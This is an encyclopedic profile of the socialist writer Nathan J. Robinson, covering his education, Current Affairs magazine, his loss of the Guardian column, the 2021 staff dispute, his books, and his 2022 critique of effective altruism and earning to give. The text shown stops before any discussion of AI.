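# Nathan J. Robinson: career, books, and writing on effective altruism and AI

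## Education, Current Affairs and The Guardian

Nathan J. Robinson (born 1989) is an English-American socialist writer and the editor in chief of Current Affairs, a small illustrated magazine of politics and culture that he co-founded in 2015. He writes mostly about American politics. Readers who follow artificial intelligence are more likely to know him for the articles on AI he published between 2022 and 2026, or for "Defective Altruism", his 2022 essay against effective altruism, a movement that has put a great deal of money and thought into the dangers of advanced AI.

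Robinson's magazine advocates democratic socialism, which aims to replace or deeply change capitalism through elections, unions and mass movements. Robinson calls himself a libertarian socialist, in the tradition of the linguist and activist Noam Chomsky. Libertarian socialists distrust both private bosses and a powerful state. His 2022 essay criticizes effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many effective altruists are also longtermists, who consider improving the far future a key moral priority because most people who will ever live may live then. Longtermists therefore give great weight to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's prospects, and they commonly count AI among the gravest.

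### From Florida to Harvard

Robinson's family moved from Stevenage, England, to Sarasota, Florida, when he was five. Goodman (2025) reported in *Utopia*, a profile for Brandeis University's magazine, that as a schoolboy Robinson led a Progressive Club that fought the school board over internet filters, which blocked sites discussing Wicca, Buddhism and Islam. He also made a sketch show with friends for public access television.

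Robinson earned a bachelor's and a master's degree in politics at Brandeis, near Boston, finishing in 2011. In January 2009 he drove with friends to Washington to watch Barack Obama's inauguration. He was full of hope, but lost it within months because Obama had picked a centrist cabinet and, in Robinson's view, met the Great Recession with half-measures. The next semester he took a course on Marxism and anarchism taught by Mark Hulliung, a historian of ideas, and the reading first drew him to the radical left. His conversion may have been gradual, since Goodman describes him as a committed socialist only "by 2016".

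Robinson has a JD from Yale Law School. In his first case as a lawyer, he and Oren Nimni, his former Brandeis roommate, worked without pay to defend an antiwar protester arrested for burning an American flag. Although the case suited his politics, he told Goodman that he found the experience "just so boring I couldn't take it".

So he turned to sociology, and earned a doctorate in sociology and social policy from Harvard. He went on leave from the programme after starting the magazine, and in early 2021 he still described himself as a student only in a technical sense. He finished in May 2022. According to *Nathan James Robinson*, an alumni entry from Harvard's sociology department, his dissertation was titled *Hostile Territory*, and its subtitle describes the subject as "Mobilizing Resources and Finding Opportunities" in the present-day democratic socialist movement in the United States.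 Lawrence D. Bobo and Bart Bonikowski co-chaired the committee, and Christopher Winship was the third member.

The subject was the revival of the Democratic Socialists of America (DSA), the largest socialist organisation in the United States. The title suggests an analysis based on two established approaches to social movements. Sociologists who study resource mobilisation attribute a movement's growth more to its money, members and organising skill than to the strength of its grievances. Those who study political opportunity look for openings in the political system, such as a divided elite or a primary election that an outsider can enter. Such an analysis of the DSA would examine how socialists found recruits and openings in a country where the two-party system has usually left them without either.

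Few sociologists had tried to answer the question. Purucker (2026), who studied a single DSA chapter from the inside, described the organisation's growth since 2016 as surprising. He found that most recruits had joined individually and online, rather than as a bloc from an existing group, and that the membership was divided between a core of activists and people who were members in name only. In his doctoral dissertation at the University of Oregon, Purucker also reviewed the general sociological literature on socialism since 2012 and concluded that it had largely neglected socialism as an active political movement.

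Goodman put the DSA at around 80,000 members in 2025. According to Jacobin's *"Movement Parties" and Democratic Socialists of America* (2026), it was about to pass 100,000 by February 2026, with nearly 14,000 members in New York City, where longtime member Zohran Mamdani had been elected mayor. Robinson was involved in the organization himself. In 2020, while his dissertation was still unfinished, he spoke at the convention of the DSA's Austin chapter.

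### The magazine

Robinson and Nimni launched Current Affairs in 2015 with a little over $16,000 raised on Kickstarter. The first issue came out in March 2016, according to Yasmin Nair, the magazine's editor at large (*What Really Happened at Current Affairs?*). The founders announced that they meant "to render all other magazines both despised and obsolete" and to help bring in an era of democratic socialism. Nimni soon left to practise law. Robinson has run the magazine from New Orleans since 2017.

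Current Affairs publishes a print issue every two months and also has a website and a podcast. Goodman places its articles between Jacobin, the best-known American socialist magazine, and Spy, a satirical monthly that has since closed. Long pieces on health care, immigration and criminal justice appear next to fake advertisements and headlines such as "Work: It completely sucks!" Freelance artists paint the covers, many of which feature animals. The joking extends to the staff page, *Our Team*, where denunciations from "foes" follow the usual praise from admirers. The foes include the conservative broadcaster Ben Shapiro ("Some magazine I never heard of"). One donor quoted there calls himself "a highly effective, Effective Altruist" and says he gives the magazine everything he does not need to live on.

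Robinson edits the magazine and is its most prominent writer. He publishes a column on the website once or twice a week and conducts many of the interviews, including a 2021 conversation with the political writer Thomas Frank. He likes to rebut opponents' claims at length. In September 2018 he published about 10,000 words arguing that Brett Kavanaugh, then a Supreme Court nominee, had lied in his Senate testimony. He has cultivated a persona to match his prose, wearing paisley ties and velvet jackets, and described the clothes to Goodman as a "cheap way of buying credibility".

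The magazine's print readership is small. In its September 2023 statement of ownership and circulation, the magazine reported a circulation of 3,795. Goodman, writing for the winter of 2025–26, gave 3,500 print subscribers. The difference is weak evidence of a decline, because circulation can include copies that go to non-subscribers.

Robinson wrote in Current Affairs' *Announcement* (2021) that the magazine had no corporate owners, advertisers or investors and relied on subscriptions and small donations. Every full-time employee, including Robinson, earned $45,000 a year. The magazine still refuses advertising, but it now has a wider range of donors. It now employs a development director to seek grants, and its listed donors include the Open Society Foundations, the Craigslist Charitable Fund and the Ben Cohen Charitable Trust.

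### The Guardian column

From 2017 Robinson also wrote for Guardian US, the American edition of the British newspaper, first as a contributor and then as a regular columnist. He lost the column in February 2021 and gave his account the same week in Current Affairs, in *How the Media Cracks Down on Critics of Israel* (2021). He explained that he wrote almost exclusively about American politics and had never written about Israel. He had earned $15,000 from the column the previous year.

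In late December 2020, Congress approved a package of Covid relief and $500 million in military aid to Israel. Robinson thought the relief was pitifully small. He asked on Twitter whether people knew that Congress could not authorise new spending unless some of it went on "buying weapons for Israel", and added, "It's the law." In a second tweet, he conceded that it might not be written law, only "so ingrained in political custom as to functionally be indistinguishable from law". Some readers called the tweets antisemitic.

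John Mulholland, the editor of Guardian US, emailed Robinson later that day. Mediaite's *The Guardian Responds to Columnist's Claim He Was Fired Over 'Joke Tweet'* printed much of the message. Mulholland wrote that no such law existed and that the claim was "fake news" regardless of what the second tweet added. He saw no use in such a remark after a year of "reckless talk" about mythical Jewish groups with power over American public life, and he objected that Robinson had singled out aid to Israel. Mulholland added that Robinson was "free, of course" to use Twitter as he wished, but was presenting himself there as a Guardian columnist.

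Robinson deleted the tweet and apologised because he needed the income. Mulholland thanked him for a thoughtful reply, but Robinson's pitches then went unanswered for weeks. By Robinson's account, his usual editor told him on 8 February that the exchange with Mulholland had made it impossible to publish him for the moment. The next day the editor told him that his column was over and that he should not bother sending freelance pitches either.

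A Guardian spokesperson disputed this, saying that Robinson "was neither a staff employee nor on contract", so the paper had not fired him. The spokesperson said that the Guardian continually reviewed its range of columnists and would welcome further contributions from him. According to the spokesperson, Robinson himself had recognised that the tweets were ill-considered, and deleting them was "his decision alone".

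The point about contracts is correct but limited. *The Guardian Fired Columnist Nathan Robinson After a Joke Tweet*, in Reason, a libertarian magazine that does not share Robinson's economic views, called the distinction trivial when a recurring column ends. The point also doesn't address why the column ended. The signatories of an open letter published by FAIR, a media watchdog, noted that the paper had not denied dropping it over the tweet. The claim that Robinson deleted the tweet freely is even weaker. Mulholland's email ended with a quoted passage that included the words "Delete this and apologise." The Forward's *Guardian columnist says he was fired because of 'joke'* reported this as Mulholland's own demand, whereas Reason found it unclear whose words they were. Either way, a columnist who received them in an email from the editor in chief would probably take them as an instruction.

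Robinson's account also has gaps. The two decisive phone calls rest on his word, since he chose not to name the editor who made them, and Reason acknowledged that the paper might have had other reasons for dropping him. Sceptics quoted by Mediaite pointed out that The Guardian had published plenty of criticism of Israel, including an editorial on whether comparisons with apartheid were apt. Robinson had acknowledged this in his article. He made the narrower complaint that the paper wanted to vet what its writers said on the subject while telling them they were free. The tweet remains the most plausible explanation, given that an angry email was followed by silence towards a writer whose work had been selling steadily. Robinson later told Goodman that he regretted backing down, since he lost the job anyway.

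### The staff dispute of August 2021

Six months later Robinson was in a dispute at Current Affairs, this time as the boss. The magazine had grown up with hardly any formal structure. Robinson called it "a structureless mess" in *The Implosion at Current Affairs*, a Gawker article that included interviews with him and three departing employees. In March 2020 the magazine had hired a business manager, Allegra Silcox, partly to work out a better arrangement. She surveyed the staff on questions from hiring and firing to whether they should have bosses at all. By her account, opinion settled on a worker cooperative, in which members run the organization with equal votes. The idea did not include profit-sharing, because nobody was seeking a profit.

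In early August 2021 Robinson told Silcox that he wanted a nonprofit instead, an option that the three employees said the group had dropped more than a year earlier for tax reasons. He left that meeting before they agreed on anything. On 7 August, at an all-staff video meeting, he complained that Silcox was trying to force through a rapid change. The next day he began removing people from Slack and sent emails asking for resignations.

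Five people made the affair public on 18 August in an open letter. Vice's *Socialist Publication Current Affairs Fires Staff for Doing Socialism* reported their charge that the editor of a socialist magazine had fired most of his workforce to avoid a restructuring that would limit his personal power. Robinson's own emails were the most damaging evidence. In one, which TheWrap's *Socialist Magazine Current Affairs Fires Most of Staff* quoted, he wrote, "I think I should be on top of the org chart", with everyone else chosen by him and reporting to him. In another, which Vice obtained for *What Happened at Current Affairs* (2021), he admitted that he thought of the magazine as "mine in my guts" and called the wish to control it shameful. He apologised within a day for cruel remarks about people's work but still wanted them to go.

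Robinson denied that he had been fighting a cooperative. He told Gawker that he had made "a horrible call in judgement" out of frustration at flat subscriptions and falling web traffic. On Facebook he argued that he had resisted staff ownership because he did not want anyone, including himself, to own the magazine. In the October announcement he attributed the conflict to weak performance, people in the wrong jobs, and an argument over how much say business staff should have in editorial direction. He wrote that it had nothing to do with working conditions, labour rights or unionisation, and he blamed "terrible mistakes" on "inexperience and ineptitude".

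Nair published the longest defence of Robinson about a year and a half later. She disclosed that she is his friend and holds an unpaid post at the magazine. She worked from emails, meeting notes and recordings; none of the former staff or board members answered her requests for interviews. By her account, nobody lost their job by Robinson's decision and nobody was organising a cooperative. One of the five signatories was not an employee at the time, and another, the managing editor Lyta Gold, sat on the board of directors. Nair treats Robinson as a symptom of an organisation that had never settled who decided what. Silcox, by contrast, told The Uprising in *Inside The Chaos At 'Current Affairs'* that the problem was "specifically about one person".

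Much of the argument over the word "fired" concerns a staff policy. A few months earlier, the magazine had adopted a rule that Robinson must put an employee on a two-week performance plan before dismissing them, except for harassment or gross misconduct. He had not done so and therefore lacked the power to dismiss anyone, but he acted as though he had it. When Kate Gauthreaux, an administrative assistant, phoned to ask whether they still had a job, he replied, by their account, that he was afraid not. Nair herself accepts that he sent emails telling people they no longer worked there.

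The plan for a cooperative was less settled than the open letter suggested. Three of the departing workers told Vice that the staff had considered nonprofit status, a cooperative, or both, and had not decided. Still, Silcox had proposed sharing power more widely, and the emails Robinson wrote at the height of the dispute are almost entirely about power. His later denial is correct about unionisation, since there was no union drive, but it does not refute the complaint that he had blocked a more democratic workplace.

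The episode delighted conservative outlets and embarrassed his allies. Newsweek (2021) noted that he had criticised Kickstarter, where he had raised his first money, over allegations that it retaliated against workers who tried to unionise. The magazine's board suspended publication for what became a month, and the magazine skipped its September–October print issue. An evacuation for Hurricane Ida added to the delay.

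The board also negotiated the departures, for which Robinson had first offered two months' pay. According to the October announcement, board members asked the staff whether they would rather stay or leave with severance, and all chose to leave. They received severance equal to their pay from early August to the end of the year, and did not have to sign an agreement to keep quiet. Robinson put the total at more than $74,000 for three staff members and three part-time contractors; Nair put it at $76,014, about a third of the magazine's bank balance. Robinson promised readers that Current Affairs would convert to charitable nonprofit status, take advice from labour organisers and encourage its staff to unionise.

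### Since 2021

In March 2026, Eugene, Ross and colleagues (2026) announced in *Current Affairs has Unionized with the Chicago News Guild* that the five of them had joined the guild, a local branch of the main American union for journalists. Robinson and the board recognised the union at once, and he wrote that he was delighted. A two-year contract followed that autumn. According to the staff's description on the website of the NewsGuild, the parent union, the contract requires just cause for dismissal, lets writers and artists keep the copyright in their work, and prohibits the use of generative AI to write articles or make art for the magazine. It also puts a worker on the board of directors. This falls well short of the equal votes that Silcox had proposed, but it gives employees a formal role in running the magazine, which they did not get in 2021.

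Robinson still edits Current Affairs and often writes for it. His books include one written with Chomsky and published in 2024, and he has written for publications including The New York Times, The Washington Post and The New Republic. His author page at The Nation, *Nathan Robinson* (2015), dates from his reporting on Turkey's campaign against Kurdish activists and lists two articles from 2026. In April he argued that The Washington Post's editorial page had come to publish propaganda on behalf of billionaires after its owner, Jeff Bezos, ruled out opinion pieces critical of free markets. In July he argued that a victory for Abdul El-Sayed, a US Senate candidate in Michigan backed by Bernie Sanders, would overturn the Democratic Party's usual assumptions about who can win elections.

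## The books and their arguments for socialism

Robinson makes most of his political case in four books. In each, he argues against a belief that he thinks decent people hold by mistake: that Bill Clinton was a friend to black Americans, that socialism is foolish or dangerous, that conservatives have the better arguments, and that the United States means well abroad. His minor books include children's books, a dream diary, *Trump: Anatomy of a Monstrosity* (2017), the essay collection *The Current Affairs Mindset* (2017), and *Echoland* (2023), a guidebook to an imaginary place.

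### Superpredator

The small Demilune Press published *Superpredator: Bill Clinton's Use and Abuse of Black America* in 2016, while Hillary Clinton was running for president. Robinson argues that Bill Clinton courted black voters with warmth and symbolism while signing and defending laws that did lasting harm to their communities.

The word "superpredator" in Robinson's title dates from November 1995, when John DiIulio, a young Princeton professor, used it in a cover story for The Weekly Standard, a new conservative magazine. He extrapolated from a study of Philadelphia boys, in which 6 per cent had committed more than half of the group's serious crimes, and predicted 30,000 more young "murderers, rapists, and muggers" on the streets by 2000. According to The Marshall Project's *Superpredator* (2020), juvenile crime was already falling when he wrote, and by 2000 juvenile arrests for murder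 had dropped by two-thirds. Hillary Clinton used the word in a 1996 speech in New Hampshire. Robinson's title applies it to Bill Clinton, though the record doesn't show that he ever used it himself.

In the extract that ran as Jacobin's *Kool-Aid and Cyanide* (2016), Robinson writes that Clinton treated his crime measures as "a positive good rather than a necessary evil". He rejects the claim, often made by Clinton's defenders, that they were a concession to Republicans. Clinton praised the 1994 crime bill for extending the death penalty, paying for more prisons and imposing life sentences for a third felony. Democrats controlled both houses of Congress when he signed it, which supports Robinson's argument.

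In *The Evictor-in-Chief*, another extract, Robinson (2016) discussed two 1996 laws. The Anti-Terrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act restricted federal judges' power to correct unsound state convictions. He cited a Columbia study of death sentences from 1973 to 1995, which found that courts had identified serious error in nearly 70% of those they fully reviewed. The Prison Litigation Reform Act required prisoners to show physical injury to win lawsuits over prison conditions. It also ended the waiver of court fees for prisoners too poor to pay, who often earned about forty cents an hour.

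The most vivid pages concern public housing. Under Clinton's "one strike" policy, a housing authority could evict a household over a drug offence without a conviction, even if the tenant knew nothing about it. Oakland's authority tried to evict Pearlie Rucker, who was 63, because her mentally disabled daughter had cocaine three blocks from the apartment. Rucker had regularly searched her daughter's room. Robinson quotes the appeals court that ruled against the policy, but the extract doesn't mention that the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in 2002. The Court held that a statute Congress passed in 1988, before Clinton took office, allowed such evictions. The policy was therefore lawful, though it may still have been cruel.

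The charge on welfare concerns the 1996 law that ended the federal guarantee of cash aid to poor families and put time limits on benefits. Another extract, Jacobin's *Bill Clinton, Superpredator* (2016), opens with Clinton losing his temper at Black Lives Matter protesters in April 2016. One of their signs blamed welfare reform for increasing poverty, and Clinton insisted that poverty had decreased. Poverty did fall in the boom of the late 1990s, but the overall rate is a poor measure of how families fared if they lost their aid and found no steady work.

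Robinson also faults Clinton for passing up a chance to roll back the drug war. It is uncertain how much a rollback would have changed. John Pfaff, a law professor at Fordham, argues that the drug war has had very little effect on incarceration rates or on racial disparities in prison, a case The New York Review of Books called "powerful." The drug war did send far more black people through the courts. Between 1980 and 2000, their drug arrest rate rose from 6.5 to 29.1 per 1,000, while the white rate rose from 3.5 to 4.6. But two Republican presidents governed for most of those years.

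The book drew less attention than Robinson's later books. In the Hong Kong Review of Books, Naish (2016) praised its depth and research and found it shocking that the Clintons had kept the goodwill of black voters.

### Why You Should Be a Socialist

Robinson's first book with a major publisher, *Why You Should Be a Socialist* (2019), is a primer for non-socialists that starts from an emotional reaction. In a passage that Elias Crim quoted in a favourable review for Christian Socialism (2020), Robinson remarks that the owner of a mansion featured in The Wall Street Journal could have saved poor children from dying of malaria. He writes that the distinction between killing people and letting them die has always seemed "fuzzy" to him, yet killers go to prison while those who let people die go on the Forbes rich list. The philosopher Peter Singer drew a similar comparison in 1972 for a different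 purpose, to argue that people in rich countries must give much more to charity.

For Robinson, solidarity leads from revulsion to socialism. He explained this solidarity in a 2020 talk at Chatham House, a foreign-policy institute in London, by quoting the American socialist Eugene Debs: "While there is a soul in prison, I am not free." He argues that someone who identifies with people at the bottom will object to class itself, because a billionaire can buy political influence and an employer can give orders to people who cannot afford to quit. Robinson infers that people should have a real say in the decisions that govern their lives, at work as well as in elections. He therefore supports public or worker ownership of major industries, and services that are free at the point of use, so that poor patients need worry no more about a doctor's bill than rich ones do. His nearer-term programme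 is that of Bernie Sanders's presidential campaigns: public health insurance for everyone, a Green New Deal of climate investment and jobs, free public college and a higher minimum wage.

Robinson calls the first part of this chain a "socialist ethic" and distinguishes it from a socialist economy. He thinks it unfair to demand a blueprint from people who have the ethic, since nobody knows in advance how to end injustice. This is a reasonable defence of protesters, but it leaves the argument for socialism incomplete, because a liberal could share all the anger and conclude that high taxes and strong unions are enough. Publishers Weekly called *Why You Should Be a Socialist* (2019) lucid but warned that its slippery terms would frustrate sceptics. The New Republic's reviewer enjoyed its "wit and fervor" but found no answer to Friedrich Hayek, the economist who argued that only markets can gather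 the scattered information needed to match supply with demand. Robinson also had no plan for when investors respond to a socialist government by moving their money abroad, as they did in France in 1981.

Robinson's libertarian socialism draws on the nineteenth-century dispute between Karl Marx and the anarchists. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books, he recalled Mikhail Bakunin's warning that a revolutionary state would keep beating people and merely rename the weapon "the people's stick". Robinson argues that the twentieth century proved libertarian socialists right, because they had predicted what would happen when a small class ruled in the name of equality. Capitalists often cite the same history as proof that they were right. He applies the same standard to private firms, and told Fitch that freedom looks like neither a typical communist country nor an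 Amazon warehouse.

Bakunin made his prediction decades before the Russian Revolution, so Robinson is not inventing an excuse after the fact. But excluding every dictatorship from socialism by definition would be too easy, and he still needs to explain how a socialist government would avoid the same fate. Micah Uetricht, then managing editor of Jacobin, pressed him on this in *Socialism Butterfly*, a mostly favourable review in Bookforum. Robinson writes that libertarian socialists "hate government and capitalism alike", and soon afterwards praises Milwaukee's "sewer socialists", who used city government to build parks and cut infant mortality. Uetricht objected that nobody can have both a pared-down state and universal public health care. The two are easier to reconcile if Robinson's target is unaccountable power, since a state can provide public health insurance without having a secret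 police, but the book leaves readers to make that argument themselves. *Why You Should Be a Socialist*, a review from the Marxist left in New York Journal of Books, complained that he never develops his libertarian socialism or reconciles it with democratic socialism.

Robinson defends utopian thinking as a way of deciding what to aim for. He asked friends and readers what their utopias would contain, and told Teddy Ostrow in The Nation's *Nathan J. Robinson Wants You to Be a Socialist* that many of the answers were modest, such as a visit to the doctor with no bill, free outdoor films and splendid playgrounds. He also wants to abolish borders and prisons. He argues that some countries already imprison very few people, so a society might gradually get to imprisoning none. He does not predict success, and prefers the word "determination" to "hope".

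That year he also published a comic version of the same exercise, *My Affairs*, a spoof memoir that he pretends to write in 2076, at the age of 87. In it, Sanders wins the 2020 election, the government merges Amazon with the Postal Service, automation does most of the work, and humanity prepares a voyage to look for alien civilisations. Goodman noted that all of this depends on the 2020 election, which Joe Biden won. The serious book has a related weakness, because Robinson is far better at describing the society he wants than at finding a way to reach it that would still work after a defeat.

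When *Why You Should Be a Socialist* appeared, Robinson reviewed it himself in Current Affairs (2019), writing as a libertarian, a liberal, a Marxist and a manatee. His libertarian points out that Americans trust Amazon more than their government. Robinson gives a good reply, that a company can please its customers while exploiting its workers. His reply on prices is weaker. He answers the argument that tampering with prices destroys economic signals with the example of a landlord who raises the rent by 500 per cent in a month. The example shows that free prices can ruin people, but it doesn't explain how planners would know what to build.

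Robinson's imagined liberal critic finds the book dangerously radical but also full of things liberals already believe, and Robinson enjoys the contradiction. He concedes more to the Marxist, who accuses him of ignoring socialism outside America. He admits that he finished a first draft before noticing that it had no section on Marx. A manatee complains that the book contains nothing about manatees, and Robinson decides it is "probably right", since he gave animal rights only one paragraph. He readily admits omissions and small errors, but is much less willing to grant that an opponent might have a point about economics.

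### Responding to the Right

Robinson wrote his next political book for readers who already lean left and want to win arguments. In Current Affairs' *I Have Now Destroyed All of The Right-Wing Arguments At Once* (2023), he traced the idea to an editor who had turned down his proposed essay on the conservative economist Thomas Sowell, saying nobody paid attention to Sowell. Millions of people did, and Robinson thought the left was losing such readers by refusing to answer.

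*Responding to the Right: Brief Replies to 25 Conservative Arguments* (2023) has two parts. The first describes common patterns in conservative rhetoric, drawing on the economist Albert Hirschman, who identified three recurring objections to reform: that it will backfire, achieve nothing, or endanger something precious. In the second, Robinson responds to 25 claims, including "Taxation Is Theft and/or Slavery", "The Nazis Were Socialists" and "Labor Unions Hurt Workers". He quotes conservatives at length before rebutting them, so that nobody can accuse him of inventing their views.

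Conservatives object that anti-discrimination law forces Christian bakers with religious objections to make cakes for gay weddings. Robinson answers that the law forces nobody to make wedding cakes. A baker who sells them must sell them to all couples, and one who cannot accept this can leave the wedding trade. In *Responding to the Right*, a critical review in Compact, Sohale Mortazavi saw this as inconsistent with the socialist view that capitalism forces workers to sell their labour, since a worker can also refuse.

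In *Why Bother Arguing With The Other Side?*, Robinson (2023) replied that a worker who walks away starves, whereas a baker can "quite easily stick to birthday cakes". This resolves the contradiction, because whether a choice is coerced depends on how bad the alternative is. But coercion is then a matter of degree, and the baker's loss can be heavy. Jack Phillips, the Colorado baker whose case reached the Supreme Court, said that giving up wedding cakes had cost him about 40 per cent of his business. Making birthday cakes did not protect him from lawsuits either, as a customer sued him for refusing to make a cake to mark both her birthday and her gender transition. Robinson mentions in passing, but declines to rely on, a stronger reply that the state may legitimately coerce people into obeying civil rights laws. That reply would require him to argue that equal treatment outweighs conscience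 in such cases, which is where he and the conservatives actually disagree.

Mortazavi's larger complaint was that Robinson mistakes politics for a debate, when it is a struggle between interests and values that no argument can settle. Robinson denied believing this. He agreed that nobody will talk a billionaire out of capitalism, and said he was writing for ordinary voters who had heard the right's arguments but never a good answer to them. He is right that organisers have to argue, because they have to persuade people to join. The letters he cites from former admirers of Ben Shapiro and the psychologist Jordan Peterson are enough to show that persuasion sometimes works. But he did not answer Mortazavi's best point. Robinson asserts in the book that no rational person can hold the right's core beliefs, yet he happily "pleads guilty" to grounding his own politics in moral values, and someone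 who starts from different values may be wrong without being irrational.

Other reviewers were kinder to *Responding to the Right*. The novelist Cory Doctorow, on his site Pluralistic, praised Robinson for taking bad arguments seriously, and Publishers Weekly called the book insightful.

### The Myth of American Idealism

The fifth of those 25 claims is that the United States is a force for good in the world. Robinson and Noam Chomsky dispute it at length in *The Myth of American Idealism*, which came out in 2024. They argue that the record of American foreign policy fits the pursuit of power on behalf of those who dominate the economy at home, although American leaders commonly present the policy as a defence of democracy and human rights that sometimes goes wrong through error. They draw on history, including the wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, and finish with the risks of nuclear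 war and climate change, which they think this pursuit of dominance makes worse.

The ideas are mostly Chomsky's. Robinson proposed a single accessible volume introducing them, and assembled the text from Chomsky's decades of writing and speaking. The argument is most convincing where American ideals and interests conflict, as when the United States has backed a friendly dictator against an elected government. It is less convincing about leaders' sincerity, because a list of the terrible harms a president caused cannot show whether he believed what he said about freedom.

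### How he argues

Robinson nearly always starts from a moral intuition and turns to theory later, if at all. He told Fitch that he once burst into tears while cycling home through New Orleans because he could not tell the people sleeping in doorways from the rubbish bags beside them. Stories like this reach people who would never read Marx. Uetricht doubted that such stories could sustain a mass movement, since most people's indignation fades quickly, and thought that socialists must also appeal to workers' interest in a better life.

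Robinson guards against unfairness mainly by quoting his opponents at length, and this has won him some credit with them. After he co-wrote a long critique of the author Sam Harris, a member of a forum for Harris's fans praised him for stating Harris's positions at their strongest. David Murphy accused him of the opposite in Open Letters Review's *Why You Should Be a Socialist by Nathan Robinson*. Murphy says Robinson quoted the economist Ludwig von Mises as if Mises had treated the Soviet Union as an experiment that proved capitalism superior, when Mises was criticising that reasoning. The charge is plausible, because Mises held throughout his career that history cannot test economic theories the way a laboratory can. If Murphy is right, even long quotations can mislead readers when Robinson has not read the surrounding pages carefully.

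Ridicule makes the books quick to read but works against their stated purpose. Robinson says he respects conservatives' intelligence and wants to win them over, but he also calls their beliefs garbage and titled his chapter on liberalism "Polishing Turds". Murphy, presumably the kind of reader he hoped to convert, felt insulted.

Robinson's remedies are almost always collective. He blames the mansion owner for letting children die of malaria, but he would rather abolish the class of people who own such mansions than have the owner pay for mosquito nets. A donation would leave the owner's power intact, and he objects to inequality mainly because of the power it gives the rich.

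## The 2022 essay against effective altruism

Robinson's preference for collective remedies over donations put him at odds with effective altruism. He set out his objections in *Defective Altruism*, which Current Affairs published in September 2022. He first heard of the movement around 2013 and found it "rather compelling". Its supporters told him that people have a duty to relieve suffering, and that many charities never check whether they help anyone. Some of them had started GiveWell to work out which charities save lives, and Robinson thought this made plenty of sense.

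Then Robinson heard a graduate student who sympathised with EA tell a law student not to become a public defender, a lawyer who represents people too poor to hire one. He said she should instead join a large corporate firm and give most of her salary to an anti-malaria charity. She became angry, and Robinson recalls that the man took her anger as proof that she couldn't handle his logic. Robinson retold the story in May 2023 in Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, where he said it happened at a graduate student party.

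By 2022 Robinson had already criticized the argument that sweatshops are good for poor countries, and some ideas of Nick Bostrom, an Oxford philosopher close to the movement. In July 2021 his magazine had published an attack on longtermism by the intellectual historian Émile P. Torres, whose work Robinson cites throughout the essay. The movement was then at its richest, with about $46 billion committed to its causes, mostly by a few billionaires. William MacAskill, another Oxford philosopher and one of its founders, had just published *What We Owe the Future*, a defence of longtermism that received wide and often favourable coverage.

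### The utilitarian core

Robinson blames the graduate student's advice on utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. He writes that if you ask a normal person whether to feed a baby to sharks to reduce the risk that a hundred other people will die, they will answer "Are you crazy?", whereas a utilitarian would want to calculate the expected harms and benefits.

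Robinson takes his main argument from the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who also argued against utilitarianism in EconTalk's *Erik Hoel on Effective Altruism, Utilitarianism, and the Repugnant Conclusion* (2022). Hoel argues that effective altruists must either keep the aim of maximising the good and accept the horrible conclusions that follow, or drop it and be left with little more than the advice to help others. Unlike Robinson, Hoel likes most of what effective altruists do in practice.

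*Why Not Effective Altruism?* (2023), a general defence of the movement by the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, is the best answer to this. Chappell describes the movement's philosophy as "utilitarianism minus the controversial bits". An effective altruist can believe that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, can keep special duties to family, and can treat helping others as one project among several. The remaining principle is that people who set out to do good should try to do more rather than less.

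Even without the sharks, that principle is less banal than Hoel suggests, because people who run charities evidently disagree about it. Chappell cites the head of Oxfam GB, who thought it would be wrong to run all the charity's programmes on this principle because children in South Sudan, who cost more to educate than children in Bangladesh, would lose out. Chappell replies that if the same money could educate 100 children in one country or 1,000 in the other, choosing the first leaves 900 more children without schooling.

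Alice Crary, a philosopher who has repeatedly attacked the movement, sets this defence aside in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*. She argues that people who judge acts solely by their consequences shaped the movement and its institutions, whether or not someone could be an effective altruist without judging acts that way. Robinson makes much the same case using the example of MacAskill, who defended sweatshops in *Doing Good Better*, his 2015 guide to effective altruism, and co-wrote an article arguing that the killing of Cecil the lion was a moral positive.

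Robinson overstates one of his examples. He says the speaker in a lecture titled "Invest in Evil to Do More Good?" urged opponents of the tobacco industry to go and work in it, and climate organisations to buy fossil fuel shares. The passage he quotes concerns only investment and is much more cautious. The speaker proposes owning fossil fuel shares as a hedge, because if the companies prosper, climate change will be worse, and a foundation that owns their shares will have more money to fight it when it needs the money most. The speaker says that this "might" be the best strategy "under certain conditions". People may still find the proposal distasteful.

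### Earning to give

Effective altruists call the graduate student's advice earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the salary. The case for it depends on replaceability. If the law student turns down the public defender's job, someone else will take it and do most of the same good, so by taking it she would add only the difference between her work and that person's. If she turns down the corporate job, whoever takes it will probably keep the money.

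Suppose she gives away $100,000 a year, which is feasible because new lawyers at the largest American firms earn more than $200,000. According to GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, saving a life costs about $5,500 with mosquito nets and $3,500 with vitamin A supplements. Her donations would therefore save about 18 lives a year through nets or 28 through supplements, or about 180 to 285 over ten years. Chappell similarly estimates that an extra $50,000 a year saves about ten people.

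The result depends on several assumptions. GiveWell can count what it costs to deliver a net, about $6, but has to estimate how many nets it takes to prevent a death. The public defender's office might be short of applicants, so that nobody replaces her and her clients get an overworked lawyer or a long wait. She might also get used to the money and stop giving. If there is an even chance that she stops after five years, the expected total falls by a quarter, to more than 130 lives. She would have to be a far better public defender than her replacement to match that.

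Robinson doesn't dispute the arithmetic. He objects in a footnote that the student apparently has to make up for all the Wall Street lawyers who give nothing. This is a fair complaint about who deserves the blame, but it doesn't help her decide which job to take. He also ridicules the implication that by choosing the public defender's office she was "essentially murdering" the people she could have saved. Yet he had blurred the line between killing and letting die himself when he condemned the mansion owner in his 2019 book. The owner already has the money and the student doesn't, which is a real difference, but it probably doesn't fully justify judging the two cases so differently.

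Some effective altruists who discussed the essay online thought the graduate student was basically right, and one regretted that the movement's leaders had stopped saying so. MacAskill had conceded that giving the argument so much prominence "may have been a mistake". Robinson suspects that the leaders changed their public message because left-wing populism had made it unwise to recommend banking to idealistic students. He took an old careers quiz from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to effective altruists, and it recommended management consulting.

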